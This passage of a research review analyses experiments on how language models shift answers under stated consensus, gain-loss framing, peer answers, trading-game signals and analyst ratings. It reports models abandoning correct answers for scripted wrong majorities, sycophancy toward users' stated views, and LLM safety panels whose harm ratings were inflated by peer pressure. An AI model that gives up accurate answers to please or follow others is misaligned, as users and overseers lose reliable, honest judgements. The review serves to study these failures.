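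Part of the conflict is only apparent, because Ge and colleagues changed the payoffs, while Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording. A model can neatly reverse its choices when gains become losses and still give different advice when the same odds are described as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure. The remaining explanations are inferences, because no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

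The most plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when there is something to calculate. In each of the three pairs of gambles, one option has a higher average payoff, and a model that multiplies correctly will find it. The advice prompts usually leave out the payoffs, so arithmetic can't settle the answer. Mikaelson and colleagues explained the stability of newer models in their token gambles similarly. An example from Knipper and colleagues also fits. It compares a surgeon who has an 11% mortality rate with one who has an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon is better, and after that the wording hardly matters.

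The permitted answers probably matter too. Ge and colleagues asked for A or B, while Zhang and colleagues also allowed "uncertain", and almost all the changes Zhang and colleagues found were to or from that answer. Removing "uncertain" wouldn't necessarily make the models consistent, because each "uncertain" answer would have to become a "yes" or a "no", and some of the new pairs of answers would be reversals.

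The models in the two studies may also have reasoned by different amounts. Kraishan found that GPT-5.1 used only 116 to 118 reasoning tokens on average, whether he allowed it about 1,000 or 8,000. Zhang and colleagues report a limit of 1,500 output tokens for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but no reasoning setting, so their models may have reasoned very little. Kraishan's results give little reason to expect that more reasoning would have helped.

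Experimenters could use the disease problem to distinguish between these explanations by varying the gamble's odds and running the same model with and without its reasoning step. If calculation produces the stability, reasoning should shrink the framing gap when one programme saves clearly more people on average, but shrink it much less at the original odds, where the averages are equal.

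## Answering after being told what others think

A stated consensus can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing one is not necessarily making a mistake. A calculation with odds shows how far a sensible judge would move toward the consensus.

### How far a consensus should move a judge

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which seem equally likely at first. A judge's own evidence points to A and is right 70% of the time, so that evidence gives odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, in favour of A. Each peer is right 60% of the time, so a peer who says B gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of B. If the peers reached their views independently, the odds from their answers multiply.

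| Independent peers saying B | Their combined odds for B | Probability that B is right, given the judge's own evidence for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 3 | 3.38 | 59% |
| 6 | 11.39 | 83% |

Two peers do not quite outweigh the judge's own evidence, but three do, even though each is less reliable than the judge. If the other peers copied the first, they all count as one, and the probability of B stays at 39% however many there are.

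Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more options, because people who think independently are then less likely to make the same mistake. With four options and errors spread evenly, a peer who is right 60% of the time picks any particular wrong option about 13% of the time. One peer's vote for B then favours B over A by 4.5 to 1, which is weaker than the judge's own evidence of 7 to 1 for A. If two independent peers vote for B, their votes together favour it by 20.25 to 1 and easily outweigh the judge's evidence.

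Researchers running conformity experiments rarely state in the prompt how reliable the peers are or whether they copied each other. The researchers write the peers' answers and often make them wrong on purpose, but the prompt contains no sign of this. When a model gives up a correct answer for the peers' wrong one, its reasoning may therefore still have been sound.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) criticises earlier experiments for not measuring evidence and social pressure separately. Its medical, investment and legal tasks include cases where a model's own signal and the choices of others are equally strong evidence for opposite answers. The evidence can't explain a consistent lean towards the group in these cases.

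### Unsure models conform more

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's experiment for small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. Each model first answered questions alone. When a question had a correct answer and the model got it right, the researchers asked it again in a dialogue where one to nine participants had all given the same wrong answer. Conformity generally rose with the number of participants. Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed when the participants gave random answers instead, so the participants' agreement caused the shift, not the longer prompt.

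The researchers also recorded the probability each model gave its answer when alone. Models had been less confident on the questions where they later conformed than on those where they never did. Llama-3-8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Under the odds calculation, less confident judges should conform more. A judge who is only 55% sure has odds of 1.22, which a single peer with odds of 1.5 outweighs.

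*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger experiment. It tested 23 open models released between 2023 and 2026, with 14 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered questions from MMLU, the harder science exam GPQA, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. The table shows how often models gave up a correct answer for the wrong one their peers named.

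| What the model saw | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The 71.0% on SimpleQA is easier to justify than the 22.8% on MMLU. The models answered only 9.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly on their own, and a model that is wrong that often should usually defer to four people who agree, unless it can tell which of its answers are correct. On MMLU, the models got about three quarters of the questions right, so they had less reason to defer.

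Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

More accurate models conformed less, but size made no detectable difference. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, had found that larger models were more independent. Qwen2, for example, kept its correct answers more often at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The two results are compatible if size helps mainly by making a model more accurate.

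In *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o an Asch-style test in three domains with increasing diagnostic uncertainty. Its accuracy fell from 100% without pressure to 30% under full pressure. With only 30 trials per condition, the true accuracy under full pressure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

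### Majority size and past record

Weng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly requiring reasoning. In the simplest test, the model saw six peers all give the same wrong answer. In a second test, the peers answered several earlier questions correctly and then got the final one wrong. In a third, they got the earlier questions wrong and then answered the final one correctly. Nobody told the model which answers were right. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong final answer to a question it had answered correctly alone.

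| Model | Peers wrong, no history | Peers right before, wrong now | Peers wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

In the last column, the peers give the right answer after earlier mistakes, so a model that abandons that answer is moving away from the group, which is not conformity in the usual sense. If the switch is a response to the earlier mistakes, it could be reasonable, since an option is less likely to be correct when people who are usually wrong choose it.

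This matters for the paper's best-known result on majority size. Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six peers to three. These figures come from the test in the last column, where the majority had been wrong before and was right now. With a majority of three, the other three peers had been right before and were wrong now. The drop shows that Llama3-70B was less likely to abandon a correct answer when three peers with a bad record backed it than when six did, not that a wrong majority lost influence as it shrank. Its rate for following six wrong peers with no history was only 14.7%.

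Hussain and Nielbo's results are better evidence on group size because they compare one wrong peer with four and involve no history. Going from one to four roughly doubled conformity on MMLU. Four peers should count for much more than one only if they answered independently, and the model can't tell whether they did. Zhu and colleagues' dialogues have the same problem, because the participants answer in turn and the ninth could be repeating the first.

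### How the opinions are presented

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on six sets of factual and opinion questions. They first measured the probability that the model gave to each option, then told it that one peer had chosen a particular option. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer chose the model's second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer chose the option it had given the lowest probability. The researchers call the probability that the model first gave to the peer's option "perceived confidence", although it doesn't measure how sure the peer sounded. The model switched most when it had given its own answer a low probability and the peer's a relatively high one, which is reasonable.

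Credentials had a smaller effect. The model switched 55% of the time for an expert in the right field and 48% for an expert in another field, though on a hard subset of GPQA the rates were 72% and 46%.

Cho and colleagues then varied how they presented groups of agreeing and disagreeing peers. When the prompt gave totals or percentages, GPT-4o mini mostly switched its answer only if the disagreeing peers were in the majority. When the prompt listed each peer's answer on a separate line, the balance of votes mattered less. The model also switched more often when the disagreeing peers came first. The same votes can be presented in any of these formats and in either order, so these differences are inconsistencies much like framing effects.

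More switching sometimes came with better results. Cho and colleagues let five copies of GPT-4o mini see each other's answers and revise their own, and counted the group as correct only if all five ended up with the right answer. Groups were correct on 18% of questions with ordinary peer messages, and on 29% when the messages included reasons, were attributed to peers with graduate degrees and put disagreement first. The reasons probably helped most, because a good reason is itself evidence. In a separate condition without peers, step-by-step reasoning raised the figure from 4% to 23%.

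A model may also react to the mention of popularity and ignore the number. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), researchers asked models to choose the better of two texts and told them that a certain percentage of people preferred one. As a check, they changed the percentage to zero, which greatly changed most models' preferences but hardly affected those of Vicuna, an early open chatbot.

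The evidence conflicts on whether peers who sound certain are more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found that phrases such as "I am sure" increased conformity in all four families of small models. Hussain and Nielbo found that, on every test, at least 21 of the 23 models were less persuaded by four peers who sounded certain than by four who just stated the answer. The two experiments used different models and different wording, and either difference could explain the conflict.

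### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared harmful changes, from right to wrong, with helpful ones, from wrong to right. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then answered again after seeing answers from six peers. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave either the same wrong answer or the right one.

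| Model | Right answers lost, baseline → all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, baseline → all peers right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Harmful changes rose by 47 points and helpful ones by 19. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, which may limit how much peers can help.

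The baseline also skews the comparison. It already includes three votes for the right answer, so making all peers right adds only three more. Making all peers wrong removes those three votes and gives six votes to one wrong answer. Without subtracting the baseline, the difference is much smaller, at 62.9% to 51.5%.

Larger models show the opposite pattern. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, four wrong peers overturned 22.8% of right answers on MMLU, while four right peers corrected 59.6% of wrong ones. The figures were 54.8% and 70.0% on GPQA, and 71.0% and 94.3% on SimpleQA. This makes sense if models are usually less sure of their wrong answers. "Easier to mislead than to correct" isn't a general rule, though it may describe those four small models against that baseline.

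Qu and colleagues also ran a control in which all six peers said they were unsure. The models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B changed about 44%. Some models evidently change their answers just because they are asked again. An experiment without such a control can overestimate the peers' influence, unless it also checks which answers the models switch to. Hussain and Nielbo checked this and found that 84% to 89% of the changed answers had switched to the one the peers named.

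### Evidence or social pressure?

Asch's students conformed on 37% of the critical rounds, and a meta-analysis cited in *The power of social influence* found an average of 25% across 44 close replications. The models' average of 22.8% on MMLU is similar but not directly comparable, because people working alone almost never misjudged Asch's lines, whereas the models missed about a quarter of the MMLU questions. Rates for the 23 models ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%.

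One ally cut conformity among Asch's students to about a quarter of its former level, but a correct dissenter cut the models' conformity on MMLU only to about two thirds. This comparison is more telling because an ally helps a person who fears standing out alone much more than a judge who is just weighing evidence, for whom the ally is one more vote.

A model has no known social cost to fear, and most of these tests don't mention any consequence of disagreeing, so the simplest explanation is that the models treat the majority opinion as evidence. But they can still behave as if they were responding to social pressure. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were in a 20-person meeting voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several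 colleagues preferred the other.

Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a named ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Neither detail is evidence about which fruit is better. Five of the six models also conformed more when told that the colleagues had seen the room, which is relevant evidence.

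These results show that something other than evidence can move a model towards a group's view, at least when the prompt describes an audience. They don't show that a model cares about its reputation. The prompt casts it as an employee, and the text it learned from contains many employees who are careful around their colleagues.

A crowd's view also differs from the user's own view because a crowd may provide several sources of evidence, while the user is one person. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the term sycophancy for favouring a user's stated position even at the expense of accuracy. The paper's own experiment had models generate popularity counts themselves. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which may reward agreement with the user in particular.

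A message such as "everyone I've asked thinks I should invest" reports a consensus and also hints at what the user wants to hear, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects a model's answer. An experimenter could separate them by having the user disagree with the crowd, as in "nine doctors recommend the operation, but I don't think I need it".

### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have proposed several ways to make models less likely to follow a wrong majority. Hussain and Nielbo compared six:

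- **Devil's advocate** adds a peer who disagrees with the majority but gives a different wrong answer.
- **Question distillation** replaces the peers' separate replies with a summary, such as "all participants have chosen B".
- **Empowered persona** tells the model that it is an independent thinker.
- **Reflection** asks the model to double-check its answer.
- **Anchored reconsideration** tells the model to judge on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it can name.
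- **Reasoning first** has the model work through the question step by step before it answers.

The first two come from Zhu and colleagues and the next two from Weng and colleagues, who tested theirs mainly by how well models kept their correct answers. Reflection roughly halved the rate at which Llama3-70B adopted a wrong answer from previously reliable peers, from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2-72B's rate from 30.5% to 45.0%.

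But a model that always ignores its peers would get a perfect score on such a test. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured both resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. Each cell below shows the change in resistance, then the change in receptivity, in percentage points.

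| Remedy | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question distillation | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered persona | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

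Every remedy in the first five rows made models less receptive. When resistance is plotted against receptivity, these five remedies and the untreated models fall close to one downward-sloping line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. Six points are few for fitting a line, but the slope was also negative within almost every model taken separately. A model that answers at once has only its own first answer and the peers' answer to go on. An instruction can make it favour one of them, but gives it no new way to tell which is right.

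Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose MMLU had 100 questions where the model is right and all its peers are wrong, and 100 where the reverse is true. Reflection would save about 8 answers in the first group and lose about 15 in the second, so it improves accuracy overall only if the first kind of question is at least about twice as common as the second. That is unlikely with competent peers, because they are usually right when they all agree.

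Devil's advocate did little for these models, although Zhu and colleagues found that it clearly helped Gemma 2 and Llama 3. On MMLU, it lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models. A dissenter who gave the correct answer did help, but providing one requires already knowing that answer.

Reasoning first was the only remedy that improved both average resistance and average receptivity on MMLU, though neither improvement was statistically significant. The gains came from the 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. In those subjects, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed detectably in the 37 subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, so the result needs to be replicated with new questions. However, someone who knew only their criterion classified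 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

As with gambles, reasoning seems to help when there is something to calculate, here because the result is evidence that doesn't come from the crowd. But it doesn't help in every design. Qu and colleagues asked their four small models to think step by step both before and after seeing the peers' answers. This cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when the majority was wrong, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model sticks to the reasoning it has written, even when that reasoning is wrong.

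Telling a model how to behave may have no effect. Cho and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to "please be agreeable" or "please be stubborn", and it changed 55% of its answers to factual questions under either instruction.

### When the consensus is about a risk

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, so they show when a model adopts other people's wrong answers. They are less informative about how a model responds when a user mentions that most investors consider a fund safe and then asks how risky it is.

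Hu and Qu (2026) ran the closest test in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*. Six small open models rated how harmful a text was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after six scripted peers had either called it unsafe or abstained. On harmless texts, Mistral-7B's average rating was 5.5 to 7.1 points higher when the peers called the text unsafe than when they abstained, depending on the set of texts. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was 0.5 to 2.5 points.

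The silent peers were again an important control. Gemma-2-9B's average rating rose from 0.6 when the model was alone to 7.6 when six peers were present but said nothing, which left little room for a stated opinion to raise the rating further. Without the silent condition, nearly all of that rise would have looked like conformity.

Rating the harmfulness of a text differs from judging the risk of an operation or an investment. Also, no published experiment appears to vary a stated consensus and gain-loss wording together. The benchmark by Malberg and colleagues tests framing and the influence of majority opinion separately. The advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues varied the wording of the odds without mentioning what anyone else thought.

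Their prompts would be a good starting point. Each plan could keep its gain and loss wordings, and either say nothing about other people, say that eight of ten advisers would go ahead, or say that eight of ten would not. This gives six versions of each plan. Suppose loss wording raises the risk rating by 0.3 points when the prompt mentions no advisers:

- If it still adds 0.3 points with either consensus, the two influences simply add up.
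- If it adds only 0.1, the consensus has settled some judgements that the wording would otherwise have swayed.
- If it adds 0.6 when most advisers are against the plan, loss wording and a negative consensus reinforce each other.

The experimenter would have to check that ratings were not already near the top of the scale, as Gemma-2-9B's were. Another version could reword the consensus itself, since "eight of ten advisers would go ahead" and "two of ten would not" describe the same split if every adviser had to choose.

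The advisers' consensus may well matter more than the wording. Models often answered "uncertain" to the advice prompts, and models conform more when unsure. To tell whether following the advisers was an error, the experimenter would have to state in the prompt how often each adviser had been right and that the advisers had decided separately.

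## Investment decisions with market trends and analyst ratings

In a trading game used by financial economists, traders know how often each private signal is correct, so they can calculate when following the crowd makes money. Most conformity tests don't include this information.

### A market with eight traders

In 2009, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published the results of one such game, played by four groups of eight people who worked for financial institutions in London. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave the game to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. All four are much less capable than the best models of December 2026.

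The players trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. A private signal, white for good news and blue for bad, is right 70% of the time. In each round, a computer picks one player, who may buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Everyone sees what that player did but not the signal behind it. A player who buys at 60 gains 40 if the asset is worth 100 and loses 60 if it is worth 0.

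Before the computer picks, all eight traders state what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal, which a single choice could not reveal.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the price. Suppose the first trader buys, and everyone infers a white signal. The asset then has a 70% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 70. If the price also moves to 70, a second trader with a blue signal should sell, because the two signals cancel out and the asset's expected value for this trader is only 50.

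Now suppose the price stays at 50 whatever people do. After two buys, a trader with a blue signal has seen evidence of two white signals and one blue one. The blue cancels one white, so the asset is worth 70. It costs only 50, so the trader should ignore the blue signal and buy.

Cipriani and Guarino's second version lies in between. A computer program, the market maker, sets the price on the assumption that there is only a 15% chance of any news about the asset, and that people trade at random when there is none. It therefore moves the price only slightly after each trade. A trader who receives a signal knows that there is news, and so learns more from the earlier trades than the price reflects.

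| Buys minus sells so far | Responsive price | Slow price | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 30 |
| 1 | 70 / 50 | 54 / 49 | 50 / 50 |
| 2 | 84 / 70 | 58 / 69 | 50 / 70 |
| 3 | 93 / 84 | 62 / 83 | 50 / 84 |

(Each cell gives the price, then the asset's expected value to a trader with a blue signal, assuming that earlier traders followed their own signals.)

With a responsive price, the value to this trader is always below the price, so herding is never profitable. With a slow or fixed price, herding becomes profitable once buys outnumber sells by two. The same holds in reverse for a trader with a white signal after a run of sells.

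### How often people and models followed their signals

Hansen and Lee call a decision "rational" if the trader would buy on white and sell on blue, even where herding would earn more, so the table uses a plainer label. The table also separates two kinds of cascade decision, which are decisions that don't depend on the signal. In a trading cascade, the trader would make the same trade, either buying or selling, on both signals, while in a no-trade cascade the trader would stay out of the market on both.

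| Decision | People, responsive | Models, responsive | People, slow | Models, slow | Models, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both signals | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Follows one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Trading cascade | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% |
| No-trade cascade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Does the opposite of both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

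(Model figures are averages over the four models. The professionals did not play the fixed-price version.)

The models followed their signals more often than the professionals did and had fewer cascades of both kinds. In all their trading cascades, the models went against the trend, selling after a run of buys or buying after a run of sells. None of the models herded in any of the three versions.

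The models varied widely around the average for the responsive price. Llama 3 followed both signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, but Nova Pro did so in 38% and Claude 3.5 in 37%, both lower than the professionals' rate.

The average also depends on chance, because each model played only four sessions and all four models faced the same random draws of asset values and signals. When Hansen and Lee ran ten sessions, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell from 61% to 45%, and trading cascades rose from 9% to 20%. The new figures are almost the same as the professionals'. With the slow price, the models still followed both signals in 89% of decisions over ten sessions, so that result is more robust.

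### One shortcut explains most of it

The models also wrote a sentence or two to explain each choice. In one round with the responsive price, after four sells and one buy, the price had dropped to 15.52. Two of the simulated traders chose to buy regardless of the signal. One explained that a blue signal still leaves a 30% chance of 100, so the asset is worth 30 and is cheap at 15.52.

That calculation leaves out the earlier trades, which had already made it likely that the asset was worthless. A blue signal lowers its expected value further, to about 7, so buying at 15.52 loses about 8 on average.

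A trader who uses this shortcut values the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. When the price is between 30 and 70, the trader buys on white and sells on blue, which counts as following both signals. Above 70 the trader sells after either signal, and below 30 the trader buys after either signal, which produces cascades against the trend. At exactly 30, neither buying nor selling seems profitable after a blue signal. Claude 3.5 declined to trade at that price for this reason, although the asset was worth about 16 and selling would have been profitable.

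A responsive price reaches 70 after a single buy, whereas a slow one passes 70 only when buys outnumber sells by six. The shortcut gives the same answers in both markets, and in the slow one they happen to match the signals. The rise from 61% to 97% therefore doesn't mean that the models judged better with the slow price.

Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.7 to classify the models' explanations. By its classification, the models used only the signal to value the asset in 63% of explanations. Between 10% and 24% mentioned the trend or earlier trades, depending on the version. This shortcut also predicts which mistakes the models made, so their explanations aren't the only evidence for it.

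Unlike the other models, Llama 3 rarely included a calculated value in its explanations. Most of them justified buying as a good deal because a white signal makes 100 more likely. This reasoning is cruder than the shortcut, but it gives the right answer at every responsive price, which is why Llama 3 did best at those prices.

### When following the signal is the mistake

With the slow price, herding was the most profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never chose it in those cases. Hansen and Lee (2026) give an example in the updated version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. Four traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a blue signal makes the asset worth 30, so selling would earn about 32. But given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even with a blue signal, so selling would have lost 21 on average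 and buying would have gained 21.

Claude 3.7 made this error in its extended thinking mode, so a reasoning step doesn't help if the calculation leaves out an input.

People also missed most of these chances to herd. Cipriani and Guarino's published figures don't show exactly how many of the professionals' trading cascades were herding, so Hansen and Lee estimated the number by simulation. With the slow price, herding was the best choice in about 40% of decisions, but the professionals herded correctly in about 4% and by mistake in another 2%. This agrees with Weizsäcker's finding that people give up their own signals too rarely.

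The models' instructions make their failure more understandable. The printed prompt states that the price equals the asset's expected value given past trades. For the slow version, it adds that the market maker will probably treat trades as uninformed, but the models must infer that the price therefore moves too little. It has no separate wording for the fixed version. If the models were also told there that the price equals the expected value, they had reason to treat a price of 50 as already reflecting the earlier trades. The 99.7% in that version is therefore weak evidence that they would ignore a crowd if told the price was fixed.

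This is nearly the opposite of what happens when models see several peers name an answer, which they often adopt. The difference may arise because a model can copy a peer's answer directly but has to turn a trade into a probability first. The game also supplies a number, 70%, that gives a plausible answer without using the other traders' decisions. No experiment has yet compared the two formats with the same models and underlying evidence.

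### Telling the models when to herd

Hansen and Lee then added a sentence to the prompt whenever herding was the best choice under their formulas. The sentence stated that the best choice was to follow the herd and buy (or sell) regardless of the signal. With the slow price, the models now herded in 47% of decisions on average, and their expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0 in the game's currency.

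The models differed in how often they followed the advice. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of their decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40% and Nova Pro in none. Nova Pro traded on one signal but not on the other. Because the prompt supplied the answer, the experiment measures willingness to follow advice, not the ability to recognize when herding is profitable.

The advice may sometimes have been wrong, so the rise in profit may be smaller than it looks. For three of the four models, Hansen and Lee's results list herding as the best choice in 87.5% of decisions, which is every round except the first. But after one buy, the slow price is 54 and the asset is worth only 49 to a trader with a blue signal, so herding can't yet be profitable in the second round. The formulas also treat every purchase as fresh evidence, even when traders are only following the herd, so they overstate what the crowd knows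 once herding begins.

Herding that is sensible for each trader can still be bad for the market. In the 2026 version of their paper, Hansen and Lee simulated markets over 100 trading periods, with traders who made each type of decision as often as the models or the professionals had. Prices approached the asset's true value faster with traders based on the models than with those based on the professionals, and still did so quickly when the two were mixed equally. With traders based on models that had received the herding advice, the typical price soon became very accurate, but in a few of the 1,000 simulated markets, wrong signals started a cascade and the price settled at the wrong extreme.

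### When red means good news

Unlike white and blue, green and red have strong associations in finance. Hansen and Lee repeated the game with green for good news and red for bad, then swapped the two. The prompt always explained what each colour meant, so the information was the same. The table shows how often each model followed both signals with the usual and swapped colours.

| Model | Responsive price | Slow price | Fixed price |
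|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 46% → 63% | 100% → 100% | 99% → 93% |
| Claude 3.5 | 36% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 | 100% → 17% | 100% → 3% | 100% → 0% |
| Nova Pro | 38% → 1% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

Claude 3.5 always did the opposite of what the signal implied, whether it was red or green, as if red still meant bad news. Llama 3 often bought with either signal. In one case, it bought at 50 on a green signal because there was "still a 30% chance" that the asset was worth 100, although its expected value was therefore only 30. Claude 3.7 was barely affected.

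This is a framing effect in the broad sense, and it was far larger than any influence of the crowd in the game. It can also make a herding score misleading. With the swapped colours and a fixed price, Llama 3's choices matched profitable herding in 75% of decisions, up from 0%, but only because the model happened to favour both colours. Hansen and Lee expect that people would struggle with swapped colours too, though nobody has tested this version on human players.

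Making the game's currency worthless, or worth a million pounds a unit, had little effect on the models' choices. Telling the models to act like typical humans, driven partly by greed and fear, raised the share of decisions that followed both signals from 61% to 90% with the responsive price. This moved their behaviour further from that of the professionals, so such a prompt is a poor way to simulate real traders.

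### An analyst's rating at the top of the page

Investors are more likely to read a long report by someone who has already reached a conclusion than to get a signal with a stated accuracy. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies, each with a rating of bullish (buy), neutral (hold) or bearish (sell) in its first sentence. They asked 19 models to analyse each report and give their own rating. The models saw the original report, a version without the first sentence, and a version whose first sentence gave a false rating.

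Hu and Zhao's "herding score" is the percentage of answers that match the rating shown or, when they removed it, the analyst's original one.

| Model | Rating removed | Rating shown | False rating shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 98.3% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
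| Gemma-7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

(The description of the set-up names GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, while the results say GPT-5 and GPT-4.)

High scores mean little by themselves. Analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 0.3% bearish, so a model that answered "bullish" without reading anything would score 72%. The rest of the report also argues for the analyst's view, and a careful reader could agree with it without seeing the rating. The useful measure is the change when the rating appears. GPT-5's agreement rose by 7.2 points, and across all 19 models the rise ranged from 6 to 21 points. (GPT-5's results for individual sectors imply slightly lower averages, about 85% and 93%, and a rise of 8.5 points.)

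The false ratings are a stronger test because they conflict with the text. Without a rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases, so its own judgement would match a randomly chosen false rating in at most 12.6% of cases. When shown the false rating, it gave the same rating in 33.5% of cases. One sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens therefore changed at least a fifth of its answers. Gemma-7B shows no such effect, since it matched the false rating in 11.5% of cases, no more often than it disagreed with the analyst without a rating. On average, the 19 models matched the false rating in 38% of cases.

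Some deference to the rating is reasonable, as it was with scripted peers, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the rating is false. But a rating that contradicts the analysis beneath it is at least a reason for doubt, and the model was asked for its own view.

### Were the ratings worth following?

Hu and Zhao checked every rating against the company's share price over the next 60 or so trading days, after adjusting for overall market movement. Within each year, they labelled the best 30% of results bullish, the worst 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral. The analysts' ratings matched these labels in 33.1% of cases.

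That is about what guessing would achieve. A guesser with no skill is right 40% of the time when saying "neutral" and 30% of the time otherwise. One who used the three ratings in the same proportions as the analysts would therefore be right in:

0.723 × 30% + 0.274 × 40% + 0.003 × 30% ≈ 32.7%

Always answering "neutral" would score 40%, higher than any model's average. Following the analyst did not improve a model's score on this measure, though no single report could show that. The labels are also a narrow test of advice, because an analyst may call a share bullish without expecting it to be in the top 30% over three months.

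To reduce herding, Hu and Zhao tried a filter that deletes opinionated sentences. It removes every sentence containing a word marked as strongly subjective in a published list of several thousand words that signal opinion.

| Model | Accuracy, rating shown | Rating removed | Opinionated sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.0% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4 | 33.0% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33.0% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
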